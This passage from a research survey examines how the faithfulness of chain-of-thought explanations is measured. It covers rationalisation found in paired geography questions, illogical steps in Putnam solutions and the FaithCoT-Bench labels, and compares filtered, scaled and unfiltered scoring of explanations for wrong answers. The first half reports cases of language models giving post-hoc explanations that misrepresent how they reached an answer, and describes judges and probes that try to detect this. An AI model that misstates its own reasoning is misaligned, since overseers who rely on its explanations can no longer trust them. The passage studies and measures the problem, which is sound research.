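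Comparable figures for the leading companies' own models are hard to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report faithfulness evaluations but use different methods, and that Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

### Rationalisation on ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for rationalisation without planted hints, since few real prompts contain them. They asked each question in both directions. In one pair, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes.

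Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its explanation was that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of a place in the southern hemisphere. By that reasoning, the answer to the second question should be yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, its explanation was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

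The full test had 4,834 pairs, and each of 15 models answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across similar questions, the model's answers had to favour yes or no by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the question where this bias favoured the wrong answer. The last two conditions exclude many cases where a model simply found one wording harder.

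By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rate was much lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These rates are far below those in the hint studies partly because they are shares of all question pairs, while the hint studies count only answers that a hint had already changed.

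Some of these cases may be recall errors. Models often justified the same answer to both questions by changing a fact, such as a film's release date. The reversed wording might have led the model to recall a different date, in which case the stated reasoning really did cause the mistake. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled whether the model arrived at the answer or the facts first. But in the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs changed the argument without changing the facts in this way, which faulty recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly detect a model's leaning from its internal state before it began to reason.

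The wrong answers were essential to this test. Without them, the only part of the Ajay River pair left would be the argument about hemispheres, which nobody would suspect.

In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. This time they kept only the correct answers and looked for clearly illogical steps in the reasoning. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one combination of values for *n* = 2, which failed, then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its answer, that only *n* = 1 works, was correct, but the text contains no such examination.

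Arcuschin and colleagues discarded wrong answers to separate unfaithful reasoning from mistaken reasoning, and filtering makes sense for this purpose. When an illogical step leads to a wrong answer, the model may have just made a mistake and reported it. When the answer is right despite such a step, the model probably got it from somewhere else, such as memory or unwritten work. However, because of this filtering, the experiment provides no information about the rationalisation of wrong answers.

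### How often explanations of wrong answers are unfaithful

These designs cannot show whether unfaithful explanations are more common for wrong answers than for right ones, because each builds the answer's correctness into the test. A comparison requires ordinary explanations for both right and wrong answers, judged by the same standard. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected such explanations for *FaithCoT-Bench* by having Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

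Two experts labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. They were instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct, and to count a chain with errors as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning.

The experts could not see the model's internal computation, so they judged the chains from their text. They classed about 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning, for instance when the model elaborated on the option it chose and neglected the others. They classed about 58% as spurious chains, which have gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign overall was a skipped step. But a model can carry out a step without writing it down, so not every chain labelled unfaithful is a rationalisation.

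Two published examples show how uncertain the labels can be. One question asks for an ethnic group where people love dancing, and the gold label is that there is no group in which everyone does. The model chose the Irish, and the annotators called its explanation unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". But a model that chose the Irish because it associated them with dancing might have written much the same explanation. The other question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it never stood for anything. The annotators called this explanation unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without saying why, but any such reversal is hard to find in the steps.

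*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reanalysed a later release of the same dataset and separated the results by whether the answer was correct. Among explanations of wrong answers, 281 were faithful and 233 unfaithful. Among explanations of right answers, 682 were faithful and 107 unfaithful. The table shows the resulting rates alongside those from the original paper.

| Version of the labels | Unfaithful, right answers | Unfaithful, wrong answers | Unfaithful, all answers |
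|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 185 of 790 (23%) | 204 of 393 (52%) | 389 of 1,183 (33%) |
| Release used in the reanalysis | 107 of 789 (14%) | 233 of 514 (45%) | 340 of 1,303 (26%) |

In the later release, explanations of wrong answers were more than three times as likely to be unfaithful as explanations of right ones. Filtered scoring would give an unfaithfulness rate of 14%, compared with 26% across all explanations. It would leave out 233 of the 340 unfaithful explanations (69%), as well as the 281 honest errors. Because honest errors outnumber unfaithful explanations among the wrong answers, these labels don't support the assumption that wrong answers usually come with invented reasons, although the original labels put the unfaithful share of wrong answers slightly above half.

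The faithfulness of explanations for wrong answers varied greatly with the kind of question. In the original labels, Shen and colleagues found 73 faithful explanations of wrong answers on the logic questions, but 79 unfaithful ones on the questions about misconceptions. They suggest that models make things up when they lack the knowledge a question requires. The overall figure of 45% for wrong answers therefore depends partly on which questions the benchmark contains.

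The dataset's labels changed between its two versions, which is another reason for caution. Unfaithful explanations of right answers fell from 185 to 107, and faithful explanations of wrong answers rose from 189 to 281. Wrong answers accounted for 52% of unfaithful explanations under the old labels and 69% under the new ones. The old labels are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the rest of the reanalysis with them.

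The release's documentation had also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that 45% of explanations of right answers and 14% of explanations of wrong answers were unfaithful. *Two Regimes* established the correct meaning by comparing the models' stored answers with the gold labels, and the dataset's maintainers later corrected the documentation. The release also has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, which disagrees with the codes on 56 explanations. By that label, 51% of explanations of wrong answers and 15% of explanations of right answers are unfaithful.

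A more basic problem is that the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong. People look harder for flaws in an argument when they know its conclusion is false, and a skipped step is easier to notice when it leads to an error. Some of the gap between 14% and 45% could therefore come from the annotators rather than the models. The reanalysis acknowledges this and makes its claim about where unfaithfulness is concentrated only for this benchmark.

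### Detecting unfaithful explanations

The reanalysis also tested whether automatic measures can identify the explanations that people labelled unfaithful. It reports AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random unfaithful explanation as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

One of the best "detectors" was simply whether the answer was wrong. The counts above show why. Wrong answers account for 68.5% of the unfaithful explanations and 29.2% of the faithful ones. Take one explanation of each kind at random. The ranking is correct if the unfaithful one comes with a wrong answer and the faithful one with a right answer, which has a probability of 0.685 × 0.708 = 0.485. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the two explanations tie, which has a probability of 0.423 and counts as half:

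AUROC = 0.485 + 0.423 / 2 ≈ 0.70

The reported figure is 0.696, for the 633 explanations on which every measure was available. This is not a usable detector, because it requires the gold label and does not use the explanation, but none of the purpose-built metrics beat it. The only measure that did was a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.782 on the full dataset. The judge was given the question, the options and the model's full response, but not the gold label.

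A metric can do well overall just by detecting wrong answers, so it is more informative to test it separately on explanations of correct and wrong answers.

| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Steps without support from the question or earlier steps | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.333 | 0.470 |
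| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 | 0.530 |

Several metrics had some success on right answers, although counting unsupported steps did hardly better than counting all steps. On wrong answers, no metric was distinguishable from chance, though the margins of error were wide enough to allow for a small effect. The step-removal figures come only from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The judge was better than chance on wrong answers but clearly worse than on right ones. Its score of 0.679 is slightly inflated because it pools four models with different rates of unfaithfulness. Within each model, the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024 and the researchers tried only one prompt, so a current judge might do better.

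If a benchmark validates its faithfulness metric only on correct answers, the metric might look useful but be unable to distinguish wrong answers with faithful explanations from those with post-hoc rationalisations.

A worse fault of the step-removal score is that it can rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones. The score is higher the more the answer's probability changes when researchers delete steps, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. But faithful explanations of right answers had the lowest average score, at 0.230, and unfaithful explanations of right answers had the highest, at 0.405. The proposed reason is that a model that solved the problem can solve it again without the missing step, whereas a model that was only justifying an answer it could not derive needs that step to support the answer.

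To check this without human labels, the researchers took problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the correct answer without mentioning the remark. The score again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

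This supports the proposed reason more than it independently confirms the result. The genuine explanations used for comparison came from problems the models had solved unaided, where a missing step should matter least. The hint may also have been unnecessary in some cases, since Llama solved 59% of the same problems when the researchers tested it again without the hint.

A model's internal states may help identify unfaithful explanations when the text is not enough. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these states. On Llama's wrong answers, it separated faithful from unfaithful explanations with an AUROC of about 0.67. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two worked better than using the judge alone. But this result is based on 144 explanations, and the same method found nothing significant on Qwen's wrong answers.

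They also trained the probe on rationalisations produced by giving a model the right answer and asking for a convincing derivation. The probe learned to recognise these but averaged 0.431 on Llama's wrong answers, which is below chance, while a probe trained on the hinted explanations averaged 0.616. Models evidently rationalise differently when instructed to than when unprompted, so detectors trained on instructed examples may fail in use.

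### Faithfulness scores that track accuracy

If explanations of wrong answers are more often unfaithful, a model's overall faithfulness score will depend on how many questions it gets wrong. Suppose two models each give unfaithful explanations for 14% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones. If the first model is 50% accurate, about 30% of its explanations are unfaithful overall. If the second is 90% accurate, the figure is about 17%. The second model looks much more faithful, although its explanations are no more faithful for either kind of answer.

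Other scores depend on accuracy in the opposite direction. Lanham and colleagues proposed a measure of unfaithfulness that takes little compute: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They reasoned that if the answer stays the same, the model did not need the steps. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested this measure in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* on three families of open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

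They noticed that weak models often favour one letter in multiple-choice questions. Such a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, but only because it would choose that letter anyway. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by the chain of thought / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

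On questions with four options, a model that always picks A never changes its answer or its letter, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always answers correctly never changes its answer either, but the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time after shuffling, so the model scores 1/0.25 = 4. The better model appears four times as unfaithful because of its accuracy, regardless of what its chain of thought contains.

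The real models showed the same pattern. Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score, which corrects for favourite letters, compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that more accurate models must be less faithful. They suggest that capable models may have learned the information in the reasoning steps during training, and so can answer without writing it out.

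Shen and colleagues' labels also show that a more accurate model can give unfaithful explanations slightly more often. On the algebra questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had an accuracy of 88.6% and Llama 3.1 8B had 75.3%, but 26% of Qwen's explanations were unfaithful, compared with 22% of Llama's.

Averaging only over correct predictions would solve just one of these problems, by preventing a model from looking unfaithful merely because it makes more mistakes. It would not fix scores that penalise a model for being able to answer without the explanation, because models can do this most often when their predictions are correct. The step-removal score was most misleading on those predictions.

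## Four ways of counting wrong predictions

Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability tests produce many separate results, which researchers average. When averaging, they have to decide how to count explanations of wrong predictions, and this decision can change which model scores best.

Suppose a model answers five questions about photographs. It gets three right, and its explanations for these score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It gets the other two wrong. It answers that the toilet is not clean because there is dirt all over the seat, and this explanation scores 0.8. It also answers that it is summer because there is snow on the ground, and this explanation scores 0.2.

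| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 5 | 0.68 |
| Filtered | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 | 0.80 |
| Scaled | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) / 5 | 0.48 |
| Stratified | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 and (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.80 and 0.50 |

To write the rules as formulas, let *n* be the number of predictions and *sᵢ* the score of explanation *i*. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if prediction *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let Σ mean the sum over all predictions.

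unfiltered = Σ *sᵢ* / *n*

filtered = Σ *cᵢsᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

scaled = Σ *cᵢsᵢ* / *n*

Stratified scoring reports the filtered average alongside the average for wrong predictions:

wrong-prediction average = Σ (1 − *cᵢ*)*sᵢ* / Σ (1 − *cᵢ*)

Accuracy is Σ *cᵢ* / *n*, so two equations connect the rules:

scaled = accuracy × filtered

unfiltered = accuracy × filtered + (1 − accuracy) × wrong-prediction average

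In the example, accuracy is 0.6, so the scaled score is 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and the unfiltered score is 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68. If explanation scores run from 0 to 1, the unfiltered, filtered and scaled results differ by at most the share of wrong predictions. The choice between them can therefore change the result by at most 0.02 for a model that is 98% accurate, but by up to 0.4 for one that is 60% accurate.

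### The rules in published work

Park and colleagues used unfiltered scoring when they calculated automatic scores, such as BLEU, for their model's explanations. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) used filtered scoring in *e-SNLI*. Their model predicted a label for how two sentences relate, then explained its prediction. They graded its first 100 test explanations by hand, with partial credit for incomplete ones. They reasoned that the model could not correctly explain a wrong label, so they counted only the 80 examples the model had labeled correctly and found that 34.68% of those explanations were correct. With zeros for the other 20, the result would have been 27.7%. Without a filter, it would have been between 27.7% and 47.7%, depending on how they graded those 20. Some credit seems possible, since they also describe a wrong label that came with "an otherwise correct explanation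 in itself".

In the e-ViL benchmark, Kayser and colleagues give each model a task score, which is usually its accuracy, and an explanation score, which is the filtered average of human ratings. They multiply the two:

overall score = task score × explanation score

Scaled scoring counts explanations of wrong answers as zero. It is meant to prevent a model from doing well by producing a few good explanations while neglecting the task. It also saves money, because nobody has to rate the explanations of wrong answers. But without ratings, nobody can work out how good those explanations were.

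In the FEB benchmark, Marasović and colleagues used scaled scoring for BERTScore but filtered scoring for human ratings, so two columns of the same results table follow different rules.

The names "filtered" and "unfiltered" come from *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022), which notes that earlier papers had used both rules and reports its own model's automatic scores both ways. *Uni-NLX* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) does the same for a later model that handles seven tasks. However, the models in its unfiltered table had no prior training on image captions, while those in its filtered table did. On a dataset of explanations for what a photograph shows, the older model led by 28.9 to 27.4 on BLEU in the unfiltered table and trailed by 33.8 to 36.1 in the filtered one. These two tables can't show whether the filter or the extra training reversed the order, but the supplementary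 material has the matching combinations.

Filtering is still in use. In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied explanations in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan deliveries, flights and similar operations. A user might ask how an airline should change its fleet if it could operate at most 15 aircraft of one type. Their system rewrites the planning program, runs it, and explains both the change and the new result. Before scoring the explanations, the researchers removed every case with an incorrect result because they thought "explaining failure cases offers no meaningful insights".

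Stratified scoring is less common. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used it when they tested whether people could guess a model's prediction from fragments of text, and *Two Regimes* used it to test detectors of unfaithful explanations. One obstacle is that accurate models make few mistakes. Plüster and colleagues had people rate 300 explanations per dataset, but their model OFA-X gets only about 180 of the 2,000 test questions in VQA-X wrong.

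### How the rule changes a ranking

Suppose model A is 90% accurate and its explanations of right answers score 0.70 on average. Model B is 60% accurate, and its explanations of right answers score 0.80 on average. Filtered scoring ranks B first, but scaled scoring ranks A first, by 0.63 to 0.48. B would need an accuracy of about 79% to match A's scaled score.

Unfiltered scoring also requires the average explanation score for wrong answers. For the table, we assume that A explains its wrong answers badly and B explains them almost as well as its right ones.

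| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Filtered | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Scaled | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Wrong-prediction average | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Unfiltered | 0.66 | 0.76 |

B wins under unfiltered scoring here, but it would lose if its explanations of wrong answers averaged less than 0.45. The filtered and scaled scores would stay the same, because they don't depend on those explanations.

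Under scaled scoring, raising either accuracy or explanation quality by a tenth of its current value raises the score by a tenth. Model A could therefore improve its scaled score from 0.63 to 0.69 by becoming 99% accurate, without writing better explanations.

Reversals like this occur in e-ViL's published results. The table shows results for two of its three datasets. In e-SNLI-VE, the task is to decide whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Kayser and colleagues developed e-UG themselves and rebuilt or adapted the other models from earlier work.

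| Model | VQA-X, accuracy | VQA-X, filtered | VQA-X, scaled | e-SNLI-VE, accuracy | e-SNLI-VE, filtered | e-SNLI-VE, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 41.2 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 43.1 |

On VQA-X, RVT drops from second place under filtered scoring to last under scaled scoring. On e-SNLI-VE, scaled scoring reverses the filtered order of the three earlier models. Their filtered scores are within 1.1 points of each other, so differences in accuracy determine the scaled ranking. On VCR, both rules give the same order. e-UG comes first on all three datasets under both rules.

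RVT falls partly because of how Kayser and colleagues adapted it. Its designers built it to explain the gold answer, and it could not answer questions itself, so Kayser and colleagues added a component that predicts an answer from the question and a list of objects in the picture. RVT's low accuracy on VQA-X is the accuracy of this added component. Multiplying by it lowers the score of RVT's explanation generator, which could have been paired with a more accurate component.

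### Easy questions and hard questions

Filtered scoring depends on accuracy, which determines which explanations it includes, even though it seems to judge explanations independently of accuracy. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two classifiers are equally good at explaining. Their explanations score 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, whether their answers are right or wrong. The strong classifier answers all the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones correctly. The weak classifier answers all the easy questions correctly but none of the hard ones.

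| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | (50 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.72 | (50 × 0.9) / 50 = 0.90 |
| Scaled | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Unfiltered | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong-prediction average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two classifiers explain equally well, but only unfiltered scoring gives them the same overall average. Filtered scoring favours the weak classifier because it drops all of that model's explanations of hard questions. If the weak classifier improved until it matched the strong one, its filtered score would fall from 0.90 to 0.72, although none of its explanations had become worse. Scaled scoring favours the strong classifier. Stratified scoring shows that the two explain their mistakes equally well, but its average for right answers has the same bias as filtered scoring.

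One remedy is to compare models only on questions that all of them answered correctly. Both classifiers would then score 0.90. Kayser and colleagues considered this for e-ViL but rejected it because the weakest model would determine which questions remained, which would bias the comparison towards those it could answer. The benchmark would also be hard to reuse, because a future model might get some of those questions wrong. Instead, they shuffled each test set once and, for each model, took the first 300 questions it answered correctly. This makes the samples overlap as much as possible, but each model is still scored only on questions it answered correctly.

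Plüster and colleagues report results on VCR, the dataset of questions about film scenes, where this problem could matter. They trained one version of OFA-X on VCR alone, another on three datasets together, and a larger model on VCR alone. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Version of OFA-X | Accuracy | Human rating, correct answers | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 million parameters, VCR only | 71.2 | 68.9 | 49.1 |
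| 470 million parameters, three datasets | 62.0 | 77.3 | 47.9 |
| 900 million parameters, VCR only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 58.3 |

Plüster and colleagues conclude that training on several datasets improved the explanations. But the version with better ratings also answered fewer questions correctly, and the additional questions it got wrong may have been the hardest to explain.

A rough calculation suggests that this does not explain the whole gain. Suppose that training on three datasets changed no explanations and only turned some right answers into wrong ones. The lost questions would make up 71.2 − 62.0 = 9.2% of the test, and their explanations would have to average only about 12 out of 100 to produce the reported scores. This is possible but unlikely, so the explanations probably did improve, though perhaps by less than the 8.4 points in the table. The larger model's gain is easier to interpret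 because its accuracy rose too.

The differences in accuracy are much larger in the operations research study. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with OptiGuide, an earlier tool, and with a language model alone. They wrote 300 queries and tested each method with several models. With GPT-4-Turbo and no worked example in the prompt, accuracy was 88% for their system, 63% for the language model alone and 30% for OptiGuide. Experts rated the explanations of correct results 9.47 out of 10 for their system, 5.63 for the language model alone and 6.59 for OptiGuide.

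OptiGuide therefore appears to explain better than the language model alone. Zhang and colleagues note that OptiGuide can handle simple changes but not complex ones, such as deleting or combining constraints. Filtering probably left it with mostly simple queries, which are easier to explain. Multiplying each rating by accuracy would put OptiGuide last, at 2.0 against 3.5 for the language model alone. These products are only illustrative because the ratings and accuracies may come from different language models. Zhang and colleagues' own system comes first under either rule.

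### When a scaled score mostly measures accuracy

A scaled score combines accuracy and explanation quality, but the ranking depends mostly on whichever varies more between models. In FEB, this is accuracy. Before comparing models, Marasović and colleagues tested different wordings of the task on a small language model. The table shows six of the eight wordings they tried for E-SNLI, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. "Labelled" means the prompt marked which sentence was which.

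| Wording of the prompt | Accuracy | BERTScore with zeros | BERTScore / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is...?" | 40.7 | 36.5 | 0.897 |
| "Is...?" | 47.5 | 42.7 | 0.899 |
| Wording from an earlier study | 61.7 | 55.8 | 0.904 |
| "Is...?", labelled | 66.6 | 60.0 | 0.901 |
| "What is...?", labelled, with a list of possible answers | 69.3 | 62.5 | 0.902 |
| "What is...?", labelled | 75.0 | 67.5 | 0.900 |

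The last column is the filtered BERTScore, which is about 0.90 for all eight wordings. The scaled score nearly doubles from the worst wording to the best, but only because accuracy does. Ranking the wordings by accuracy alone would give the same order.

The explanations may have been equally good under every wording, but BERTScore probably would not have shown a difference if there was one. When Marasović and colleagues compared three sizes of model on the same task, the average human rating rose from 16.7 for the smallest to 32.7 and then 41.6, while filtered BERTScore rose only from 0.900 to 0.903 and then 0.905. They reported the scaled BERTScore, which rose from 71.3 to 79.1. Better accuracy accounts for about 7.4 of those 7.8 points.

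Human ratings vary enough to affect a scaled score. GPT-3 had the highest rating on E-SNLI, at 42.4, but it was only 65.4% accurate, so its scaled rating would be 27.7. The largest of the three smaller models, which was 87.4% accurate, would score 36.4. The middle one would tie with GPT-3, even though people rated its explanations almost 10 points lower. These scaled ratings are estimates because the raters saw equal numbers of each label, while the accuracies come from the ordinary test data.

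### Working out the score of wrong answers

If a paper reports accuracy along with filtered and unfiltered scores, a reader can calculate the average for wrong predictions by rearranging the second equation:

wrong-prediction average = (unfiltered − accuracy × filtered) / (1 − accuracy)

Plüster and colleagues provide these figures for OFA-X. On e-SNLI-VE, its accuracy was 80.9%, its filtered BERTScore was 80.9 and its unfiltered BERTScore was 80.6. The average for wrong answers is therefore

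(80.6 − 0.809 × 80.9) / 0.191 ≈ 79

Rounding in the published figures could change this by about half a point. BERTScore was thus nearly the same for explanations of wrong and right answers, even though the human references are explanations of a different answer when the model is wrong. Unfiltered and filtered BERTScore are therefore almost identical, and would be at almost any accuracy, while scaled BERTScore is close to 0.8 times accuracy.

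Measures of word overlap drop further. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. For OFA-X on e-SNLI-VE, it was 32.0 for right answers and works out at about 27 for wrong ones. For NLX-GPT on VQA-X, Sammani and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.07%, a filtered ROUGE-L of 51.5 and an unfiltered ROUGE-L of 48.7, which gives about 35 for wrong answers. One likely reason for the larger drop on VQA-X is that a model that gives the wrong answer may describe something else in the picture, while explanations in e-SNLI-VE tend to reuse words from the statement, whichever label they support.

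The same calculation can also expose faulty figures. On VCR, it gives OFA-X a SPICE score of −2.4 for wrong answers, but SPICE, which compares the objects and relations mentioned in two texts, cannot be negative. The published accuracy, filtered scores and unfiltered scores therefore cannot all describe the same set of predictions. For the same reason, the calculated BERTScore of 54 for wrong answers, compared with 79.8 for right ones, is not reliable.

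Plüster and colleagues define scaled scoring in their text as multiplying each explanation's score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. But most of the scaled results in their tables for e-SNLI-VE match accuracy multiplied by the unfiltered average. The difference is small for BERTScore (65.2 instead of 65.4) and larger for CIDEr (89.0 instead of 93.4), a measure of word overlap that gives extra weight to rare phrases.

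They also point out that Palaskar and colleagues described scaled scoring in an earlier paper but appear to have reported filtered scores. A scaled score cannot exceed accuracy if no explanation can score above 100%, but one model in that paper had a BERTScore of 91.2 on VQA-X and an accuracy of 86.3.

### Joint scores in other fields

Researchers in fact-checking, question answering and object localisation also score a prediction together with its supporting evidence. In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark from 2018, a system labels each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. For the first two labels, it must also return sentences as evidence. The main measure, the FEVER score, is the share of claims for which the system gives the correct label and, where the claim requires evidence, returns at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators selected.

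Suppose a system is given 100 claims that all require evidence. It labels 80 correctly, finds complete evidence for 70, and does both for 60. The FEVER score, which is the scaled result, is 60%. The filtered result is 60/80, or 75%, and the unfiltered result is 70%. For 10 of the 20 wrongly labeled claims, the system found the right sentences but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Those claims get no credit in the FEVER score, just as if the system had found no evidence.

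HotpotQA, where systems answer a question and select the supporting sentences, allows partial credit for both. Its joint F1 starts by multiplying the precision and recall of the answer by those of the evidence:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

If the answer is completely right, joint F1 equals the F1 of the evidence. If the answer shares no words with the gold answer, joint F1 is zero, however good the evidence is. In between, the score depends on how many words overlap, which is a poor guide to how wrong an answer is. Suppose the gold answer is "Henry VII" and a system selects exactly the right sentences but answers "Henry VIII". One of its two words matches, so answer precision and recall are both 0.5, and joint F1 is 0.5 even though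 the system named the wrong king.

In object localisation, a system names the main object in a photograph and draws a box around it. When the system has learned only from image labels, researchers often draw the box around the strongest region of a heatmap. They usually accept a box if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. One common measure, top-1 localisation accuracy, also requires the system to name the object correctly, so it is a form of scaled scoring.

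Another measure removes the effect of classification errors by computing the heatmap for the gold class, whatever the classifier predicted, and checking only the box. Suppose a classifier names 70 of 100 objects correctly and its boxes are good for 55 of those. With heatmaps for the gold class, the boxes are also good for 20 of the other 30. Top-1 localisation accuracy is 55%, and localisation accuracy with the class known is 75%.

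The 75% covers every image, as an unfiltered score would, but for the 30 misclassified images the heatmap explains a class the model did not predict. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky because of its collar, the heatmap for "wolf" might cover the animal, while the heatmap for "husky" would show the collar. RVT's original design did the same with text by explaining the gold answer. Supplying the answer removes wrong predictions from the test, so the score doesn't measure how well a model explains its own mistakes.

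## The arguments for requiring a correct prediction

Researchers who drop explanations of wrong predictions, or score them as zero, usually justify this in a sentence or two. Some hold that an explanation of a wrong answer cannot be correct. Others could point out that the dataset has no suitable human explanation for comparison. A system might also neglect its task and still earn a high score if explanations of wrong predictions counted. These reasons apply to different measures and do not all support the same rule.

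### Whether a wrong answer can have a correct explanation

In e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues counted only explanations for correctly predicted labels because "for incorrect labels, the model would not produce a correct explanation". Kayser and colleagues assumed for the e-ViL benchmark that "an explanation is always false when it justifies an incorrect answer", though they called this a "simplified scenario" and adopted it only "for now". Plüster and colleagues described solving the task as "a core requirement for a meaningful explanation".

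None of them sets out the argument in full, but it appears to have two premises:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to justify the answer.
2. Nothing can justify a false answer.

Every explanation of a false answer therefore fails at its purpose, though the explanation itself can still be true. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". If a model labelled this pair "contradiction" and gave the same explanation, the explanation would be true but wouldn't support the label.

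One real example from Camburu and colleagues has an explanation that is true and supports the wrong label. In the first sentence, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera. In the second, three people in hoods pose for a picture. The gold label is "entailment". One model predicted "neutral" because being in the middle of a street does not mean that the men are posing. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation 0, noting that it does not account for the men facing the camera but is otherwise correct. Another model predicted "entailment" and explained only that "three young men are people", which earned 0.33 for covering one of the three required points. The zero makes sense if an explanation has to show why the gold label is right, but it is harsh as a grade for the reasoning, since the explanation for "neutral" has one gap and the explanation for "entailment" has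 two.

The second premise also conflicts with the familiar philosophical point that a person can be justified in believing something false, which Edmund Gettier noted at the start of *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that the chance of rain is 90% and predicts rain. One such day in ten will stay dry, but the reasons for expecting rain were just as good on that day. The same is true of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, because the answer depends on later events. Scoring an explanation zero whenever the prediction is wrong would penalise some sound explanations for bad luck.

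Defenders of the rule can reply that in most of these benchmarks, the photograph or pair of sentences normally contains enough evidence to settle the answer, so a wrong answer usually means the model missed or misinterpreted some of it. The model's explanation is then a poor justification even when judged only against the available evidence.

This reply supports the claim that explanations of wrong answers are usually false, but e-ViL assumes they always are. Others make the claim more mildly. Marasović and colleagues quote Kayser and colleagues as writing that an explanation of a wrong answer is "expected to be false". Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes the e-SNLI work, likewise does not expect correct explanations of incorrect labels. That expectation may be a good reason not to pay for ratings of these explanations, but it is a weak reason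 to record zeros as though someone had checked them.

### What has to be true in an explanation

A defender of the requirement can accept that people have justified false beliefs and still insist that an explanation requires truth. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives a classic account that supports this view. It divides an explanation into the explanandum, a sentence describing the thing to explain, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. In a sound explanation, every sentence in the explanans is true and the explanandum follows logically from the explanans, so the explanandum must also be true.

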